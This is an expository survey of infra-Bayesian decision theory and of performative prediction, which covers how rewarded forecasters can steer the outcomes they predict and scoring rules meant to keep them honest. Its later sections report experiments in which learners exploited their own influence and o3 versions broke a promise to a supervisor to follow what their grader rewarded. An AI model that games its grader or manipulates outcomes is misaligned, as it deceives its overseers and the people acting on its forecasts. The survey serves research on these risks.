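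A Bayesian whose beliefs about the questions don't depend on his own answers will bet anyway. Whichever question he hears, either "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least ½ of being correct under his beliefs, so a bet seems to be worth at least $0.05. An infra-Bayesian player can include in her set every way of choosing the question. Any fixed plan to bet then loses in the worst case, so she refuses. A Bayesian could also avoid the loss, but only with a hypothesis in which the question depends on what he is going to say. If the player could toss a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, betting would earn $0.05 on average. Appel and Kosoy don't assume that such a coin exists, because the environment may be able to read or bias an embedded agent's random numbers.

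### Why updates must remember what did not happen

If an agent with a credal set updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that it was right to make. Appel and Kosoy show this with an example in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip before saying "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them.

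- In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", because this helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The expected rewards before the toss then depend on what it plans to say if the coin shows heads.

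| Plan if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The better plan is to say "tails". Suppose the coin shows heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of ½, so an ordinary update doesn't favour either. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

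The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping two things for each distribution μ. One is m, the part of μ that agrees with the observation, without rescaling it to add up to 1. The other is b, the expected reward from the branches that the observation has ruled out. The agent then values a plan by the lowest value of

(expected reward under m) + b.

After heads, m has a total probability of 0.5 in both environments. The tails branch contributes b = 0.5 in COPY and b = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, the same values as before the toss. The agent says "tails", as planned. The full theory also rescales the results, but this doesn't affect the agent's choices.

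The update needs b as well as an unscaled m. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. The second would have very little expected reward left in m, so without b it would usually look like the worst case, only because most of its reward lay in branches that did not occur. The drawback of this remedy is that an infra-Bayesian's beliefs also depend on the rewards and on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's depend only on the prior and the evidence.

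### Environments that predict the policy

Worst-case reasoning can also represent an environment that responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, suppose again that the open box holds 5 and the closed one holds 10 or nothing. The agent could use a hypothesis containing two environments, one for each prediction a perfect predictor might make. Taking only the closed box would then be worth 10 or 0, and taking both would be worth 15 or 5. The worst case is 0 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, so the agent would take both and get 5.

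This calculation includes cases in which the predictor is wrong. Appel and Kosoy exclude them with what they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent unlimited reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction.

| | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 10 | unlimited | 10 |
| Take both boxes | unlimited | 5 | 5 |

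A branch with unlimited reward is never the worst case, so the agent evaluates each action as if the predictor had foreseen it. It takes only the closed box and gets 10. This method requires policies that don't randomise. An agent that randomised between the two actions would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward would be unlimited in both environments.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of Gelb's series, replaces the unlimited reward with missing probability. If the agent contradicts the prediction, that branch ends and its probability disappears. The agent now minimizes its largest expected loss. Missing probability adds no loss, so the worst case is again one where the prediction is correct. If a learner's hypotheses include this model and the problem repeats, the learner must eventually take only the closed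 box to keep its regret low. Bell and colleagues had shown that standard value-based learners end up taking both boxes.

The framework and evidential reasoning can lead to different choices. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is then a sign that there are no termites. But an owner with a policy of paying gets the letter in the 99 percent of cases without termites, and so loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner who refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses because it evaluates the whole policy.

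The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when it sees the box full. The best policy is to take only the second box when it is full, which earns 10. But the hypothesis also contains an environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes when the second is full, and so leaves the second empty. The agent then never sees the second box full and can't show that the prediction is wrong, so the worst case is at most 5 whatever the agent would have done with a full box.

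Gelb's series calls the missing condition pseudocausality. It requires an optimal policy for which any other policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with that policy is also optimal. In this example, an agent that always takes both boxes sees an empty box and gets 5. This outcome is consistent with an optimal policy that takes both boxes only when the second is empty, but always taking both is not optimal. If pseudocausality holds, policies that are optimal for the infra-Bayesian model become optimal for the original problem as the agent gives more weight to the future.

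Some noise can fix this failure. Suppose the predictor fills the second box 1 percent of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full then sometimes contradicts that prediction. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both in every round, the probability left in that branch after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 percent after 459 rounds.

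### Regret against a guaranteed reward

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applied these ideas to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's outcome. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended them to a wider class of decisions. A hypothesis M gives a credal set M(a) for each action a. In each round, the learner picks an action, and nature chooses any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for that action and draws the outcome from it. This choice can vary between rounds and depend on everything that has happened so far.

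Let V be the highest reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, found by taking the worst case for each action and then the best action. Robust regret over T rounds is

TV − the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose a courier has two routes. One has an average reward of 0.5, and the other averages between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how other drivers react. V is then 0.6, so the courier's target over 10,000 days is 6,000. If the second route averages 0.8, a courier who always uses it earns 8,000 and has a regret of −2,000.

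The target is lower than the reward of the best action in hindsight, but that reward can be unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result that, in some problems with several steps per episode, regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The learner estimates the outcomes with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits, on average, if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies outside that hypothesis's set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. Since no bettor's wealth can exceed this total, the forecasts can't stay far outside the true hypothesis's set for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error for N hypotheses is at most ln(2N/δ), however many rounds there are. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 12.2.

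Forecasts inside the set can still be too optimistic. If the true hypothesis is only that an action earns at least 0.7, a market can keep forecasting 0.9 while the action earns 0.8. An additional bettor therefore bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, which limits the total overestimate to order √T.

The learner then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help tell the hypotheses apart. For robust linear bandits, in which linear equations define the credal sets, its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound grows linearly with Z, the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with Z². The bound also gets worse if the credal sets meet the boundary of the set of possible distributions at a shallow angle.

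The other main result covers episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where nature chooses each transition from a credal set. Over T episodes, the regret is of order H√(S³AT), again up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After adjusting for a difference in how the two papers scale rewards, and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, or 20 million with ten states and two actions. The result requires the environment to reset after each episode, which rules out permanent traps.

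### How much computation robust learning needs

Appel and Kosoy's bounds do not cover computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) shows that, in a special case, a learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. In this case, actions and outcomes each range over a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome. The set of solutions to these equations must not be close to tangent to the outcome ball. No learner can achieve regret of lower order than √T, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known.

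For each action, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes it considers possible. The region starts out too small, which makes the worst cases look better than they are, so the learner is optimistic about actions it knows little about. It repeats the most promising action until the average outcome falls too far outside the region, and then enlarges the region. This happens only about log T times and adds regret of order √T each time.

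A simpler version that repeats every action for a fixed number of rounds has regret of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak proved this bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a polynomial-time learner would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Two such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, and letting the actions range over a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

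### Objections and replies

Worst-case reasoning can seem too pessimistic. If 60 percent of the odd-numbered bits are 1, betting on 1 would earn 0.2 per bet, but an agent that has only the hypothesis about even bits never makes that bet. The agent can be given narrower hypotheses as well, such as one that keeps the claim about even bits and adds that each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.55. Appel and Kosoy point out that if several hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret against all of them earns at least about the highest reward that any of them guarantees. Here that is 0.9 per pair of bits instead of 0.8. If the odd bits later stop following this pattern, the narrower hypothesis becomes false, but the guarantee of 0.8 remains.

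An agent can give some weight to a hypothesis under which anything might happen and still choose between plans. If the worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does, the hypothesis lowers the value of every plan by the same amount and does not affect the choice. It affects the choice only if some action would make the worst case less bad.

The guarantees depend heavily on which sets the designer includes. The set of all distributions is always true, but it never gives the agent a reason to bet. A narrow set gives stronger guarantees but may be false, and if every hypothesis is false, the theorems guarantee nothing. The framework therefore weakens realizability without removing it. Gelb's series describes one systematic way to build sets by merging many detailed states into one. If a robot's chance of crossing a room varies between 0.7 and 0.9 with details it doesn't track, its model can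 allow the whole range. A plan's worst-case value in that model is a lower limit on its value in the detailed world.

A comment on *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency, makes a broader objection to ideal theories of rationality. Under such a theory, an agent typically searches through all practical strategies and follows the best, but that search is not itself practical. The objection applies to Solomonoff's predictor and to logical inductors, which need more computation than the predictors or traders they compete with. It applies less to Kosoy and Pathak's learner, which runs in polynomial time even though the environment may use any amount of computation to choose outcomes within the set. So far, that result covers only a narrow class of problems. For episodes with several steps, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm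 achieves regret of order √T.

The most troubling objection concerns an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent has beliefs about the whole physical world, including itself. Such an agent can only act as if no event had negative value, which conflicts with the common view that creating people who suffer is actively bad. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that, under some reasonable extra assumptions, infra-Bayesianism in general has the same restriction.

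Worst-case reasoning can leave an agent with no reason to prevent suffering. Suppose an agent loses 10 units of utility if a certain kind of suffering happens anywhere in the universe, and its hypotheses don't constrain what happens in distant regions. In the worst case, the suffering already happens somewhere out of reach, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it nearby. The agent can still gain by bringing about a good event, because in the worst case that event happens nowhere else.

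The regret bounds for bandits don't have this problem, because the rewards depend only on the agent's actions and the outcomes it observes. Adding a constant to make every reward positive doesn't change the agent's choices. The difficulty arises when an agent cares about things it will never observe. In 2025 Marcus Ogren proposed a non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism. In the simple case above, a hypothesis that limited the amount of suffering in distant regions would restore the agent's reason to prevent suffering nearby only if the loss also grew with the amount of suffering, or if the hypothesis left some chance that the distant regions contained none.

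## What a rewarded predictor has reason to do

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that answer questions and make forecasts but don't pursue goals of their own. Designers could train an oracle with a proper scoring rule, which gives honest forecasts the highest expected score as long as the forecasts don't influence what they predict. But people consult forecasts to decide how to act, so the forecasts would often have such an influence. What an oracle then has reason to announce depends on how its designers train it.

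- A *score-maximiser* takes its own influence into account and announces the forecast with the best expected score.
- A *stop-gradient forecaster* adjusts its forecast to the outcomes it expects, but treats those outcomes as fixed while it does so. The name comes from a software command that makes a training program treat a quantity as a constant.
- A *retrained forecaster* has no model of its influence. Its owner refits it to recent data from time to time.

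In the theatre example, where g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the score-maximiser announces 1.0 and the theatre sells out with probability 0.8. The other two designs end up at the correct forecast of 0.6.

In the bank example, a forecast of failure makes failure more likely. The score-maximiser announces a failure probability of about 0.03 or about 0.97. Both have the lowest possible expected squared loss, about 0.10, although the bank fails with probability 0.10 after the first announcement and 0.90 after the second. The other two designs settle at 0.15 or 0.85, the outer correct forecasts, depending on where they start.

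### Making the world easier to predict

Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting system whose makers want it to be as accurate as possible. A later post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems*, lists what goes wrong in the story. The system's predictions cause the events they describe, so stocks rise when it predicts they will, and the system nudges the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

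*Predictors as Agents* gives a more detailed version of the argument, in which an AI lab trains a model to predict what a video camera in the lab will record. The researchers consult the model about their plans, so its forecasts affect what the camera sees. An accurate forecast must therefore be a fixed point, and there may be several. Suppose Bob suspects his coworker Alice of plotting against him and checks what the model expects her to do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it instead predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The post argues that the model would choose whichever future was easier to predict.

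Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the model gives the denunciation a probability of 70 percent and the support 30 percent, and outputs them in those proportions. Each forecast makes itself come true, so the camera records the two outcomes in the same proportions. Training adjusts the model's probabilities to match what the camera records. They already match, so they don't change, even if the second future is much easier to predict in detail. The author now expects such a model to favour futures that are simpler for it to learn, which could still have strange results but is different from searching for predictable futures.

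The retraction holds only for some training methods. Suppose the theatre's forecaster currently announces 0.6. Ordinary gradient training holds the outcome fixed and calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored. On average, no change would have improved the score, so the forecast stays at 0.6. Another method might try 0.59 on some Saturdays and 0.61 on others and compare the results. The average loss is 0.241 at 0.59 and 0.239 at 0.61, so this method raises the forecast and keeps raising it until the forecast reaches 1.0.

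Treutlein and Hudson explain which common methods work in the second way. Policy gradients make outputs more likely when they have led to high rewards, and Q-learning estimates the score of each possible forecast. Both favour the forecast that scores best when the forecast's influence on the outcome is included. A search over training settings does the same if it keeps the settings with the lowest accumulated loss, even when the training inside each run would have left the forecast at 0.6.

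A language model that learns to predict existing text can't change that text, so its training never rewards steering outcomes. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, such as policy gradients, to reward a model for forecasts that score well. If the training questions were settled before the model answered them, its forecasts still can't affect the outcomes. But if the questions are open and people act on the answers, the same algorithm rewards forecasts that make the outcome more certain.

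*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes some less direct routes. A model might learn during training to search for high-scoring forecasts and keep doing so once its forecasts influence outcomes. Economic competition could also favour the predictors that score best, whatever method produced them.

A predictor may not recognise its influence as its own. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) suggests that the predictor's model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic without giving that machine any special status. A follow-up by the same writer, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, points out that self-fulfilling prophecies could still occur. If the predictor believes that some machine's forecasts always come true, it may predict whatever it thinks that machine would announce, without noticing that it is that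 machine.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is wrong

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better scoring rule could make honesty pay for a score-maximiser. Let B(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability q. Under a strictly proper rule, B is a convex curve, one that bends upwards. A forecaster who announces p when the true probability is q has an expected score of

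B(p) + B′(p)(q − p),

which is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so honesty pays best when q is fixed.

If the forecast has influence, q is g(p). Raising the forecast slightly then changes the expected score at the rate

B″(p)(g(p) − p) + B′(p)g′(p).

The first term, the reward for accuracy, is zero at a correct forecast. The second, the reward for steering, is zero there only if the forecast has no influence at that point (g′(p) = 0) or B is flat at that point (B′(p) = 0). Under squared loss, B is flat only at 0.5. At any other correct forecast between 0 and 1 where g′(p) ≠ 0, the forecaster gains by announcing a slightly wrong number.

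Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that makes this forecast the only correct one but not the best-scoring one. This holds even for response functions with slopes below 1, which dampen the forecast's influence. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also correct is zero.

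The size of the error follows from setting the rate of change to zero:

p − g(p) = g′(p) × B′(p)/B″(p).

For squared loss, B′(p)/B″(p) equals p − ½, so the error is at most half the slope of the response. With a slope of 0.2, a forecast can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. In simulations with straight-line responses, the largest errors reached half the slope for slopes up to 0.5.

Another simulation used five outcomes and 1,000 random linear responses, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the distance when two probabilities are each off by 7 percentage points. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real responses resemble random matrices, but the errors are large enough to matter to someone relying on the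 forecast.

A score-maximiser doesn't always distort the world more than a forecaster who ignores the forecast's influence on the event. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) compares the two when an event's probability depends linearly on the forecast. Suppose the event would happen 60 percent of the time without any influence, and the influence has strength 0.3. The forecaster who ignores the influence announces last period's frequency, 60 percent.

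| Public's response | Forecaster | Forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the forecast | Naive | 60% | 60% |
| Follows the forecast | Score-maximiser | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| Goes against it | Naive | 60% | 54% |
| Goes against it | Score-maximiser | 54.4% | 55.7% |

When people follow the forecast, the score-maximiser exaggerates and makes the event more likely. When they go against it, the score-maximiser is more accurate than the naive forecaster and changes the probability less.

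### Scoring rules that come close to honesty

The formula for the error shows that a designer can reduce it by choosing a rule that keeps B′/B″ small everywhere. If B(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. The rule gives a score of e^(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) if it doesn't. With K = 50, the theatre's score-maximiser announces 0.62 instead of 1.0, and the theatre sells out with probability 0.61. Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to prove that, when there are two outcomes and the slope of the response has a known limit, some proper rule brings the best-scoring forecasts as close to correct as desired.

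The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the true probability. With K = 50, misreporting by a given amount is penalized about 4,200 times more heavily when the true probability is 2/3 than when it is 1/2. A model trained on this rule might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Any other rule with an equally small error has the same defect, because the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

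The rule also creates a preference among correct forecasts. Since e^(Kp) rises with p, a predictor that maximises its score in the bank example would announce a number close to 0.85, and the bank would probably fail. Using e^(−Kp) would reverse the preference, so the designer has to know in advance which outcome is bad.

For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to the influence's strength. The reason is roughly geometric. Forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and B is a bowl above it. A forecaster can misreport sideways, along a contour line of the bowl, if doing so pushes the real probabilities uphill. The penalty is large compared with the gain only where the contour line bends sharply. A rule that worked everywhere would need every contour line to be a tiny loop, but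 the loops have to widen to fill the triangle. This argument doesn't apply to two outcomes, because those forecasts lie on a line and there is no sideways direction.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. He constructs a simple class of rules that remove this incentive in his model, which also includes audits.

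### Treating the outcome as fixed

A designer can instead remove the steering term from training. Treutlein and Hudson describe the resulting forecaster as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses the forecast p that scores best given a belief q, and the other sets q equal to g(p). The game is in equilibrium when neither part can do better by changing only its own choice. This happens if and only if p = q = g(p), so the equilibria are exactly the correct forecasts.

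Small gradient steps can find a correct forecast where full retraining fails. If g(p) = 1 − p and the first forecast is 0.2, retraining alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. If each step instead moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the observed frequency, the next forecasts are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.35, and they approach 0.5. With small enough steps, the method converges from nearby starting points whenever the slope of the response at the correct forecast is below 1, however negative it is.

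This makes forecasts honest but not necessarily harmless. In the bank example, a stop-gradient forecaster that settles at 0.85 is correct, and the bank probably fails. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this design to a score-maximiser because it gives decision-makers accurate information and doesn't search for the correct forecast that scores best. Which correct forecast it reaches depends on its starting point. They consider an oracle safest if it predicts only things it cannot influence. If that is impossible, its owner could try to use it only for questions with one correct forecast, whose consequences are acceptable.

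### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle design, a random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. The oracle is scored only on those occasions, when its answer can't have had any influence, so it has reason to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on oracles also tried to avoid such influence by asking about worlds that the oracle can't affect.

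Suppose the theatre sells out with probability 0.3 when nobody hears a forecast. The oracle then announces 0.3 every week, but in the weeks when the public hears this, the theatre sells out with probability 0.45. The oracle's forecast is correct only for weeks when nobody hears it. This kind of forecast is useful to a health ministry deciding whether to issue a warning about an epidemic, because the ministry needs to know what would happen without one. A theatre manager deciding how many ushers to hire after the forecast is out needs the 0.45 figure.

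Training is also slow, because only hidden answers are scored. If the device hides 1 percent of them, 10,000 forecasts produce about 100 scores. And hiding the answer doesn't stop an agent that has a copy of the oracle.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

A forecaster can also give a separate probability for each decision that people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one always follows. As at the school with the cut-off, no single number is correct. A conditional forecast gives many infections a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and both numbers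 are correct whatever the policymakers do.

A conditional forecast works if it affects infections only through the policymakers' decision. If frightened citizens also stay at home after reading it, the probability of an outbreak without distancing depends on what the forecaster announced. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when a designer knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

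But a correct forecast may not score best, because people observe only the result of the decision they make. Hudson gives the example of a hospital where patients of a certain type have a 90 percent risk of dying with ordinary treatment and 20 percent with extra care. If the hospital gives extra care whenever a single forecast of the risk of death exceeds 70 percent, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent. The patients then get no extra care, and 90 percent die.

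With conditional forecasts, the hospital compares the two risks and chooses the lower one. An honest forecaster announces a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. The hospital gives the care, and the expected squared loss is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster announces 90 percent without the care and 95 percent with it. The hospital withholds the care, so the false 95 percent forecast is never tested, and the expected loss on the accurate 90 percent forecast is only 0.09.

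Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. With a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker always take the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Later work showed that forecasters become honest if the decision-maker chooses every action with some positive probability, but the hospital would then have to withhold effective care from some patients at random. A rule that rewards the forecaster according to how good the outcome is can also work, but the designer must then specify what counts as good, which is one of the difficulties oracles were meant to avoid.

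Boeken and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary score with an unbiased estimate of the forecaster's error. Suppose the theatre has two independent performances after the same announcement p, with outcomes y₁ and y₂. The expected value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − g(p))². This is zero for the correct forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1.0, so a forecaster minimising this loss announces 0.6. The spread of the outcomes no longer affects the expected loss, so the forecaster gains nothing by making them more predictable. This version needs at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, which an election or a war doesn't provide. At the bank, all three correct forecasts would have an expected loss of zero, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer the harmful one or to avoid it.

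### Predictors that compete

Hudson's remedy uses two or more predictors and gives each one its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If a predictor steers the hospital towards an action with more predictable results, the others benefit from the predictability as much as it does, and the advantage cancels out. Each predictor is then rewarded only for being more accurate than the others about the results of the action the hospital takes.

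The hospital takes the action that has the best single forecast from any predictor. Suppose the true risk with extra care is 20 percent, but both predictors forecast 95 percent. If one of them switches to the true figure, the hospital gives the extra care. The honest predictor then has an expected squared loss of 0.16 and its rival 0.72, so the honest one gains 0.56. If a predictor instead forecasts too good a result for a bad action, a rival can gain by forecasting that action honestly. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital takes the action it would choose if it knew the true risks, and that all predictors are honest about that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so a designer has to build in the competition deliberately.

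The actions must also be specific enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence the choice of dish, for example by forecasting that the meal will disappoint. More detailed descriptions create far more actions to compare, but Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list finds the best of a million actions in about 20 comparisons.

In toy experiments, Hudson trained small models on a problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting them improve their scores by influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate about the other actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained to compete avoided both problems. In a second experiment, training a manipulative model against a slightly different version of itself removed the manipulation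 faster than taking away the incentive did.

None of these experiments tested the method on a language model. The results assume that the predictors know the same facts, and the equilibrium argument also assumes that a rival's forecast stays fixed while a predictor considers changing its own. Two copies of an evidential reasoner might not make this second assumption. If each takes its own lie as evidence that the other will tell the same lie, it expects a score of zero whatever it announces, so the competition gives it no reason to be honest. Hudson's training program avoids this problem during training by holding the rival's forecast fixed.

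### Checking whether forecasts have influence

None of these remedies is necessary if the forecasts have no influence, and an owner can test this by announcing forecasts at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, divide cases randomly into two groups, give one group a forecast of "yes" and the other "no", and compare the outcomes. If the event then happens with probabilities a and b, each group needs about

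3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

cases before the difference is likely to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. For the theatre, where announcing 0 or 1 leads to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, this is about 8 Saturdays per group. For the weaker response, with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.64, it is about 186. An effect of one percentage point near 0.5 needs about 19,000 cases per group. Even these numbers are optimistic, because they mark the point at which the expected difference only just reaches the threshold.

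The method assumes that forecasts have a similar effect on everyone. If they help some people and harm others equally, the averages may not differ. The method also requires someone to issue random forecasts, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for a patient's chance of survival.

### Learners that discover their influence

An early experiment tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence when nobody intends them to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a learner two random quantities to predict, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost never exploited this.

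The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave the worse forecast in the current round to make later rounds easier. Each learner still trained only on its current loss, but replacement favoured those that happened to benefit from their own earlier influence.

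A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the reward by ½ in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect, and ordinary policy-gradient learners did. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning also produced it in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. The Q-learner usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly observed cooperation in rounds that followed cooperation, and its estimated rewards for the two actions were about equal. The agent in the button example presses red because of the same confusion between correlation and effect.

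Krueger and colleagues propose moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefits another learner. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests, but it did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training increased accuracy in that simulation and also sped up changes in the readers' interests and the mix of readers. Among learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

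The tests used very small learners in environments built to contain the incentive, so they don't measure how often commercial recommenders or forecasting systems act on it. They show that changing the training method can expose an existing incentive, even if the loss function stays the same.

### Language models that follow their grader

Much larger models can learn to adapt their behaviour to the process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

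Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

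| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

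Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal reward-seeking. In tests designed to detect it, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted on the grader's preferences in 39 to 42 percent.

The results make one part of the Predict-O-Matic argument more plausible. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that represents its grader and acts on what the grader rewards. If such a model also understood that its forecasts affect their outcomes, it could behave like a score-maximiser, even if its developers had trained it only on already settled questions. But the experiments involved code and promises, not forecasts, and no model could make an outcome more predictable. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations, and the run left out the safety training that a released model would receive.

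The experiment also provides evidence about whether text about AI can change how AI systems behave. If it can, published predictions about AI could affect their own accuracy by entering the training data. The invented documents changed the models' behaviour, but not always toward the preference they attributed to the grader. Both sets made the early version of o3 break promises much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because both sets discussed honesty so much. The documents also described what graders and company leaders want rather than how AI systems behave, and the extra training presented them in concentrated form. The experiment therefore doesn't show that forecasts of deceptive AI would make a model deceptive if they were scattered among the billions of other pages in its ordinary training data.
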